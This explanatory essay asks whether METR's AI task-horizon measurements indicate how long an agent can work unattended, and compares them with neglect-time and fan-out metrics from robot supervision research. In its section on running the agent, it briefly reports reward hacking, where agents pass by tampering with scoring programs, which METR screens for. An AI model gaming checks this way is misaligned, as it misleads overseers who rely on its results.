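# Whether AI task-horizon measurements indicate how long an agent can run unattended

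## Agents, unattended runs and four ways to count time

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person typing in each one. Agents write and test software, answer customers and sort email, and a single assignment may take a few seconds or several hours. The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours has a roughly even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person five hours.

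People who use agents often want to know how long they can leave one alone. Researchers who study robot supervision measure this as neglect time, the average time a machine's performance stays above a chosen level when nobody intervenes. METR's time horizons are also given in minutes and hours, and many readers have taken them for a kind of neglect time. Whether a horizon can be used that way depends first on what each number measures.

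### What happens during a run

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, applies the word to any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* instead emphasizes repetition, the feature that matters for questions of time: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

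In an AI agent, software called a scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run a test. The scaffold carries out the request and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model reports that the job is finished, the scaffold reaches a limit, or a person steps in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, include scaffolds. When METR tests a model, it chooses among these and several other scaffolds, tuning its choice on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. A run is one pass from assignment to stop. METR gives each task six independent runs, each with a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

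An intervention is any human act that corrects, redirects, answers or unblocks an agent during a run. Some interventions respond to a request from the agent. Anthropic had Claude sort half a million completed Claude Code turns by why the agent stopped (a turn is the work between one human input and the next). The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In another 12%, the agent stopped to request missing credentials or access, without which it presumably could not continue. Users initiate other interventions. In a matching sample of half a million interruptions, users supplied technical context or a correction in 32% and interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, users already had the help they needed, so an interruption does not always mean that something went wrong.

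An unattended run is a stretch of agent run time in which nobody intervenes and nobody is watching. Claude Code asks the user to approve every action by default, but users can switch that off. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that they had stopped approving each step but were still watching the work. If so, an experienced user may have closely supervised a half-hour in which the log records no intervention, and that half-hour would not count as unattended.

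In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put the average user's time with the tool at 20 hours a week. Checking on an agent every few minutes during those hours leaves the user little freedom, whereas someone who can safely check twice a day can start several agents at once or go home. But with fewer checks, an agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start of a run may spend hours building on the misunderstanding. Some actions also can't be undone, such as emailing a customer, and Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that these made up 0.8% of agents' actions. It also estimated that 73% of tool calls came from agents with a person involved in some way, which gives an idea of how much supervision could be removed.

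### One job, four numbers

In an invented example, a programmer asks an agent to move a small firm's billing records from one database to another. A skilled person who had never seen the project would need 4 hours. The agent finishes in 50 minutes. At minute 12 it stops to ask which of two date formats to use, and the programmer answers at once. At minute 31 the programmer notices that the agent is rewriting a file it should leave alone, and redirects it. METR measured the agent's model five months before the job.

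| Quantity | What it counts | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | The working time of a skilled person without prior knowledge of the project | 4 hours |
| Agent run time | Clock time from the agent's start to its finish | 50 minutes |
| Time between interventions | Clock time from the start, or from one intervention, to the next intervention or the end | 12, 19 and 19 minutes |
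| Calendar time since measurement | The age of the published figure on the day of the run | 5 months |

Human task time measures a task's difficulty. If a task takes a person 4 hours, its human task time is 4 hours whether the agent takes ten minutes, takes two days or never finishes. A time horizon is the human task time at which an agent's predicted chance of success falls to a chosen level.

An agent's run time depends on factors unrelated to the job's difficulty, such as the speed of the computers that serve the model. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they need to look up less. In the example, the agent is 4.8 times as fast as the person. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary so much with the company that hosts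 the model and the agent's set-up. Anyone who wants to convert a horizon into clock time therefore needs another source for the agent's speed relative to a person's.

Of the four, the time between interventions comes closest to measuring how long a person can leave the agent alone, but it is hard to interpret. In the example, the last stretch ended after 19 minutes because the work was done, so the agent could manage at least that long without help, but how much longer is unknown. The two stretches that ended in an intervention average 15.5 minutes, and including the last stretch raises the average to just under 17.

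The two interventions would also have had different consequences if the programmer had been away. At minute 12, the agent would have lost time waiting for an answer to its question. At minute 31, it would have rewritten the file with nobody noticing, carried on, and perhaps reported success at minute 50. The log would then show a longer gap between interventions and a worse result. So these gaps depend on how attentive the person is as well as on how good the agent is.

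Calendar time matters because the models change quickly. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon METR had measured as of January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about twelve hours. She does not take the twelve-hour figure literally, since METR's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, an agent's maker could replace the model inside it within five months.

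### How human hours became running time

METR's chart plots human task time against each model's release date. It does not include agent run time or the time between interventions, so a reader who takes it to show how long an agent can work alone is misreading it.

The chart spread far beyond the specialists who could be expected to know this. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over it for signs that the boom was speeding up or slowing down. As the figures spread, the word "human" tended to drop out. When METR credited Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the technology site The Decoder ran the headline *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The investment firm Foundation Capital, citing METR, wrote in *Software, meet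 your new user* that the longest task an agent can complete autonomously had grown from 2 hours to 12 in a year. Both statements are defensible if the reader knows that the hours measure how long a person would take, but neither says so, and "lasting" suggests that they measure how long the AI works.

Other writers appear to treat task horizons as running times. Metavert's website entry *METR Benchmarking* says that in early 2024 the leading models "sustained autonomous work for roughly 4 minutes", and puts this first in a list of METR's horizons. The Prompt Factory's newsletter *"You Are Not Hireable" and Other Bold Claims* summarises *2026*, an essay from another investor, Sequoia Capital, which argues that agents able to keep at a long task supply the last ingredient of general intelligence. According to the newsletter, agents "work reliably for ~30 minutes today", with performance doubling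 about every seven months, and should reach a full day's work by 2028, a full year by 2034 and a century by 2037. The century makes sense only as an amount of human labour, since nobody forecasts that an agent started in 2037 will run for 100 years. The 30 minutes, however, reads as time on a clock.

Careful accounts can also make this mistake, or come close to it. The New York Times reporter wrote that what people really wanted to know about agents was "how long they could work before getting stuck". He then explained, correctly, that METR records how long a human expert needed for each task the agent completes, but he didn't point out that these are different quantities.

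METR answers "No" to the first frequently asked question on its time-horizon page, which is whether the term means the length of time that current agents can act autonomously. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, put the same correction first in a list of misreadings that he wrote for METR in January 2026. He explained that the horizon is the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and that the AI usually does the work much faster. Anthropic gave a similar warning a month later, when it compared METR's figure for Opus 4.5 with its own records of how long Claude Code works at a stretch.

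MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", a label that the New York Times article repeated. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) blamed the chart's fame, writing that a measure that turns into a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". He and METR's staff had several errors in mind, including reading the chart as a measure of running time and reading it as a forecast of how many jobs AI could take over. In November 2026 METR published new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review again remarked that people had often misinterpreted the original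 chart, and attributed this to the complexity of the measures.

Complexity is probably only one reason for the misreading, because the misreading is also partly right. The agent works without human help in METR's tests, so each task it completes probably has some bearing on how long people can leave agents alone.

### Three premises

Suppose, then, that someone reads that a model has a time horizon of five hours, gives an agent built on that model a job, and goes away for five hours. The decision rests on three premises:

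1. A horizon in hours is a running time.
2. Success on test tasks carries over to unattended work.
3. A published figure still describes the agent in use.

Taken literally, the claim that a horizon is a running time conflicts with METR's definition, but the definition does not settle a looser version of the claim. If agents need a fairly steady fraction of the time that people need, a horizon might convert into a running time, and from there into a length of time for which it is sensible to leave an agent unattended. The conversion would also have to account for the horizon's 50% success rate, since few people would leave an agent unattended if it were as likely to fail as to succeed.

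Whether success carries over depends on what the test tasks are like. METR draws them mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria that a computer can check. It likens the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who knows the project well. Kwa notes that none of the tasks behind the original chart involved a back-and-forth with a person. Much paid work is less tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures published by OpenAI and Google that agents' horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than the chart suggests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on jobs its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, though Newsroom America adds that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

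METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. The page's update log runs to 8 May 2026, and it gives no horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7, which were all recent at the time. A user may have one of these or a newer model. Even if a user's model has a horizon there, the user may be running it in a different scaffold from the one METR chose, with different tools and different rules about when to stop and ask.

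## How a time horizon is measured

To measure a time horizon, METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks and records how often an agent succeeds at the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results and reads the horizon off it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this procedure and applied it to 13 models from 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 version uses the same procedure with a larger set of tasks.

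### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 for the study so that it could also measure models from before 2023. These take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The paper gives examples from across the range:

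| Human task time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing custom code for a graphics processor |

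HCAST tasks come with written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. Some programs return only a pass or a fail, while others return a score between 0 and 1, for which METR sets a success threshold. METR had people complete every task at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. It keeps most of the tasks private so that models don't train on them.

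Many tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can do one crossword can probably do others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Four crosswords then count as much as two unrelated tasks.

### Timing people

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The original paper uses more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

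METR calculates a task's human time from successful attempts only, using the geometric mean of their durations. For three attempts, this is the cube root of the product of the three durations. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the human time is 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours and 20 minutes. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Thomas Kwa estimated in his notes for METR that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

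*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent statistical study, reports that METR typically has about four human attempts per task in the current set, but has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded. For those tasks it uses an expert's estimate. Cotra adds that the set contains far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the times for the long ones are more likely to be guesses. The human times are therefore least certain in the range where the best recent models have their horizons.

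### Running the agent

After the agent has attempted each task six times, METR inspects the results before calculating anything. It checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. It also looks for reward hacks, in which an agent earns a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs, and METR's staff find others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. According to METR, the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

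Six runs at one task are less informative than six independent runs would be, because their outcomes usually match. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs had the same outcome. If the runs were independent and succeeded with the probability that the standard curve predicts, they would expect this in only about 60% of pairs. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so METR would learn more about a model from a new task than from a seventh run at an old one.

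### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a list of the agent's successes and failures. It summarizes them with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h50 − ln t)))

- p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task whose human task time is t.
- h50 is the 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
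- β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is the exponential function that reverses it.

When t equals h50, the logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1 and the probability is 1/2. METR publishes this value of t as the horizon. The formula can also be written as p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h50)^β), which shows that the prediction depends on the ratio of the task's length to the horizon.

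Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and β is 1. The curve predicts 80% success on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. With a β of 2, the predictions become 94% and 6%, but the horizon is still 4 hours. Two models with the same published horizon can therefore have quite different success rates on short tasks, which people are most likely to hand over without checking.

METR estimates h50 and β together by logistic regression, which finds the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. Results on the few long tasks can strongly affect the estimates. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that a model's horizon probably rises further if it succeeds on the tasks of eight hours or more, whether by luck or by overfitting (learning the peculiarities of similar tasks in training).

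To estimate the margin of error, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose published horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human task time adds the same amount of difficulty for the agent, because it uses the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between task time and difficulty from the results of 26 models. Human task time predicted difficulty well over most of the range, and the relationship was close to METR's straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, though, longer tasks were hardly any harder. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is thus a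 much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that they did not convert into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched the horizons from a standard logistic fit almost exactly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the standard method may in effect estimate a general ability and express it in hours. If so, METR's chart could rank models well even where the hours are somewhat off. Someone who uses the hours to plan an agent's day is relying on the less certain part of the measurement.

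### What errors in the human times do

The usual calculation treats each human task time as if METR knew it exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for the uncertainty in those times, which widens the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%.

Failed human attempts had a larger effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours. METR leaves such attempts out because, as Kwa explains, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He acknowledges that including them would lengthen the measured times. ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%, so a published horizon of 5 hours would become roughly 6.4 to 7.4 hours.

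This kind of correction does not change which tasks the agent completes or how long it takes. But a person who left agents alone for the length of their horizon would now stay away up to 2.4 hours longer, only because METR's contractors had sometimes failed.

Errors that all run in the same direction would change the horizons more. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals typically differ in how quickly they do a task, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the 5-hour model anywhere from about 2.2 to 11.5 hours. The rate at which horizons grow barely changed in any of these variations. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

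### What the calculation leaves out

Nguyen and Fithian describe the table of data behind the curve. Each row identifies the model, task and run, and records whether the run succeeded and how long the task takes a human. The table has no column for how long the agent took. If one agent spent ten minutes on every task and another spent three hours, but they succeeded equally often, they would have the same horizon, provided the slower one stayed within METR's time limit.

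The rows also don't show when a failed run went wrong. An agent that misreads its instructions in the first minute gets the same zero as one that works well for hours and makes a mistake near the end. Someone who checked after ten minutes might catch the first failure, but the second would not have happened yet.

Time-horizon measurements also don't cover interventions, because nobody intervenes during a test run. Claude Code's users often have to choose between approaches, but METR's tasks have no user who could do this. The tasks therefore can't measure how often an agent would need an answer from someone, or how much a quick answer would improve its chances of success.

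Kwa illustrates why this matters with a hypothetical model that has a three-year horizon. That horizon could mean that the model can replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the job with no contact at all. He says there is no right answer, because METR's tasks include no such feedback. The procedure measures which tasks an agent can complete alone, and does not vary how much help the agent gets.

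An agent's run time can also differ from the task's length because of what METR counts as one task. METR treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times rather than one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people, or 1,000 copies of an agent, could each take one problem. Searching ten million words for a few specific details could be divided in the same way. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

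An agent that works through the 1,000 problems one after another, taking ten minutes on each, will run for almost a week. Even if its horizon is only a few hours, it may well do this unattended and get most of the answers right, because a mistake on one problem doesn't affect the next. The same agent might spend forty minutes on the debugging job and fail, since an early wrong guess can spoil everything that follows. The horizon describes only work like the debugging job, so anyone deciding how long to leave an agent alone would want to know whether its work is of that kind.

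### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Ordinary work relies on context much more than METR's self-contained tasks do. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description. For example, someone who maintains software remembers its past bugs and can guess where a new one comes from. They also know the organization's priorities, so they know whether to apply a quick patch or make a thorough repair.

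How long a job takes a person depends heavily on how well they know the project. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with their time horizons if the contractors' times defined the length of each job. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a job that METR counts as five hours might take someone who knows the project between 17 minutes and an hour. A user who estimates a job by how long it would take them personally could therefore unknowingly hand over one that is, by METR's measure, much longer than the agent's horizon.

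In the original paper, METR also tested whether messiness makes tasks harder for agents. It rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, resources were limited or the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on both, and METR found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off. These results date from early 2025, when the leading models had horizons of around 50 minutes. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison could not include work that only a person can judge.

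METR later compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, which assesses the work as a whole, and found that agents performed substantially worse under holistic scoring. An automatic test can confirm that a program gives the right outputs, but it may miss confusing code or a missing explanation. In a related note linked from its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, would not be merged into the main project. Such failures are a problem for unattended runs because an agent can pass all its tests and finish on its own, and the defects appear only when somebody reads the work.

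Kwa gives another reason to expect automatic scores to overstate the models' abilities. Developers train models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade, so any automatically graded test resembles the training. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, and Kwa says this is hard. METR mostly designs tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and machines, though Kwa accepts that choosing tasks this way may introduce some bias.

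Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR applied its method to other domains and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on screen work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world.

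In some domains a horizon may have little meaning, because the time people need for a task hardly predicts whether agents succeed at it. METR found this with tasks about understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between human time and agent success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found a similar result in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa had expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and says he still doesn't know why it failed.

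### The task sets of 2026

METR has revised its tasks mainly because models became too capable for the old ones to measure well. Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families. It added tasks that take people longer and, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the release, removed flawed ones. Within weeks, METR described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it.

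The much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, again raise the problem of converting between difficulty and human time. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the roughly straight-line relationship between the two might not hold beyond the current range of about 30 hours. The line could flatten, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become steeper. A 100-hour horizon might then be a much smaller or larger advance over a 30-hour one than it would be if the line stayed straight.

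According to Newsroom America, the update's open-ended tasks test judgment relevant to AI research, and the models did worse on them than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

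Newsroom America links the weakness to a lack of feedback. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The lack of feedback probably also affects an agent during a run. A coding agent can run its tests, see a failure and correct itself with nobody present, whereas an agent pursuing a poor research idea may not notice the problem for a long time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

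## Neglect time in the supervision of robots

METR's tests record whether an agent finishes a task alone, but not how its work changes from minute to minute while it is unattended. Robotics researchers at Brigham Young University began measuring this change in robots in the early 2000s. They wanted one person to run several robots at once, for instance in a search for disaster victims, so they needed to know how long each robot could go without attention.

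### A curve and a threshold

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed judging a robot's autonomy by how its effectiveness declines once the user stops attending to it. They called this neglect tolerance and plotted the robot's current effectiveness against the time since the user last paid attention. The neglect time is the time at which this curve drops below the minimum effectiveness the user will accept.

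Their example is a robot that accepts a compass direction, drives that way until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops and waits. On a single drive, the robot makes full progress until it stops, and then none. Its effectiveness declines smoothly only when averaged over many drives, because the obstacles are at different distances.

Suppose ten of these robots set off. One stops after 10 seconds, another after 20, and so on until the last stops after 100. They run for 55 seconds on average, but someone who wants to keep the group's average performance at 80% or better has to come back after 30 seconds, when the third robot stops. Olsen and Goodrich describe both ways of measuring neglect time, timing individual robots and reading the averaged curve. The two methods can give quite different results, and neither predicts when a particular robot will stop.

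The curve also depends on the surroundings. It falls faster when obstacles are closer together, because the robot stops sooner, but it stays the same in a bigger field with the same number of obstacles per acre. Neglect time therefore depends on how often the robot encounters problems, whereas a time horizon is defined by the length of the whole task.

### Measuring the curve

To draw such a curve from data, researchers need a score for the robot at every moment. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had people guide simulated robots through mazes. They scored each robot by dividing how much closer it had come to its goal, measured along the shortest route, by how far it could have traveled at its top speed of 30 inches per second. A robot that heads for its goal at full speed scores 1, a stationary one scores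 0, and one moving away from its goal scores below 0.

They also needed people to ignore a robot for known lengths of time, and used a secondary task to make this happen. The operator worked with a robot for as long as they liked and then clicked a button. The computer locked them out of that robot for a randomly chosen period and gave them something else to do, either guiding a second robot or adding and subtracting two-digit numbers. Meanwhile it logged the first robot's score. The log also showed how long the robot took to recover when the operator returned. Forty students who had never driven the robots completed 120 ten-minute sessions, using three methods of control:

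| Method | What the operator does | What happened under neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers with a joystick while the robot avoids obstacles | Performance fell to zero almost at once |
| Point-to-point | Tells the robot what to do at the next intersection | Performance was at or near zero after 30 seconds |
| Scripted | Places a series of markers on a map for the robot to drive to | Performance was still about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds |

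These results are for mazes of medium complexity, which the researchers estimated from the number of intersections and the amount of clutter. Teleoperated robots did recover faster when the operator came back. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich's earlier account of the experiment, reports that a teleoperated robot returned to its best performance within a few seconds, about ten seconds faster than the others.

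Crandall and colleagues also sketched the curve they would expect from a fully autonomous robot. It is a flat line, since the robot performs equally well however long people ignore it, but with the technology of the time they expected the line to be lower than a teleoperated robot's peak. Because the line is flat, the neglect time is unlimited if the user's minimum acceptable performance is below it and zero if the minimum is above it.

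Eight other students drove a real robot around a condemned building, with Tetris as the secondary task. The point-to-point robot had higher peak performance than the scripted one, but its performance declined faster. Scripted control had looked better in the simulator, where the robot always had its correct location. In the building it did not always have it, so the markers on the operator's map did not always match the right places on the floor.

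The method does not specify which threshold to use. Crandall and Goodrich used 50% of peak performance. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) points out that lowering the threshold lets the operator stay away longer but also lowers the robot's average performance. It also reports that, beyond a certain share of the operator's time, more interaction made the robots perform worse. The 2005 paper suggests that a threshold could instead be a level of confidence, such as being 90% sure that the robot won't fail. This would suit someone who worries more about the occasional bad run than about the average.

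### How many robots one person can run

A robot that can work alone for an hour is not much help if it then needs an hour of attention. The second quantity in this research is therefore interaction time, the average time a person must spend with a robot to restore its performance. Olsen and Goodrich combined the two, with IT for interaction time and NT for neglect time:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

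fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT

Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Fan-out is its inverse and estimates how many robots one person can keep working acceptably.

If a robot needs 20 seconds of interaction and then runs for 60 seconds, its attention demand is 20/80, or 0.25, and the fan-out is 4. After attending to one robot, the operator has time for three others before the first needs help again. Either doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or halving the interaction time to 10 seconds would raise the fan-out to 7. For a mixed team, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich add up the robots' attention demands, and the total must not exceed 1.

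Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and instructing it. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out most, because each time a person switches to another robot, they have to work out what it has been doing.

Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements on single robots could predict how a team would perform. They measured the curves with 13 people, predicted how long teams of three robots would need to collect nine goals, and had 24 other people run the teams. Most predictions were close, but in the most complex mazes, teams that relied on point-to-point robots finished much faster than predicted. Their operators had stationed robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. The formulas assume that each robot has a separate job, but these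 operators had the robots share the work.

### Why Olsen and Wood measured activity time

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. These times were consistently longer than people left the robots alone in practice.

Videotapes showed that this happened because people could see that a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got stuck. They often didn't trust a robot to find its way around small obstacles, so they gave it nearer goals than it could have handled. The researchers also had no good measure of how much a robot's running time overlapped with the time people spent attending to it.

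The failed method resembles a METR test, in which the agent works with nobody to intervene. If users of software agents behave like these operators, even a perfect measurement of how long an agent can work alone would overestimate how long people leave it alone.

Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which starts when the user gives a command. It ends when the robot stops making progress, completes the command or receives a new one. Unlike neglect time, it includes periods when the robot is running and the user is watching it. They related the two with this formula, where O is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active:

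AT = O × IT + NT

Fan-out then becomes AT/IT. If the robot works throughout the interaction, O is 1 and the result is the same as in Olsen and Goodrich's formula. If the robot is idle during the interaction, O is 0 and the fan-out is lower by one. Driving a car is an example of complete overlap, because the car moves while the driver steers. Its neglect time is close to zero, so a person can drive only one car at a time.

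To measure fan-out directly, they gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active at regular intervals. Their first subjects received a fixed payment, and some made little effort. The researchers then held races with cash prizes for groups of eight people, and fan-out rose. The races used three types of robot and two densities of obstacles:

| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
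|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at the goal and stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around the obstacles it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The benefit of easier surroundings depended heavily on the robot. Removing about a third of the obstacles increased fan-out by almost 80% for the planning robot but only 14% for the bouncing robot.

### Waiting and false alarms

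The basic formula assumes that the operator arrives as soon as a robot needs help. In practice the operator may be busy with another robot or may not have noticed. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested a version from earlier work by Cummings and a colleague that adds the time robots spend waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

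With 60 seconds of neglect time, 20 of interaction and 10 of waiting, the fan-out is 3 instead of 4.

Twelve people ran teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze. The best team size was between four and six, since people with larger teams left more robots behind when time ran out. The formula with waiting time predicted fan-out fairly consistently, but too low. Without waiting time, the predicted fan-out rose almost in step with the size of the team that was measured.

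It rose because neglect time rose. People with only two robots tended to micromanage them, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, while people with eight left them alone. Operators of larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, which made trips longer. The robots were equally capable in every team, so much of the difference came from how busy the operators were.

People also attend to robots that don't need it. *Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to include these false alarms and also false negatives, which are presumably cases where a robot needs help and doesn't get it. The extended model estimated the performance of real and simulated soccer robots better than the original did. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*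 (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) reported that accounting for false alarms significantly reduced the predicted fan-out in every case tried. The same group compared two tasks in *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2010) and found more false alarms in the more complex one.

In the example with 60 seconds of neglect time and 20 of interaction, if the operator spends another 20 seconds of each 80-second cycle on a robot that is working properly, the attention demand doubles to 0.5 and the fan-out falls from 4 to 2.

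### Performance when the result comes at the end

The maze experiments depend on having a score at every moment. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledged that performance is often easy to measure after a task but difficult to measure during it. They assumed that continuous measurement was possible and left other cases to future work. A software agent's performance usually can't be measured continuously. Halfway through the billing job in the earlier example, the agent might have copied half the records, but if it has misread the dates, those records could all be useless.

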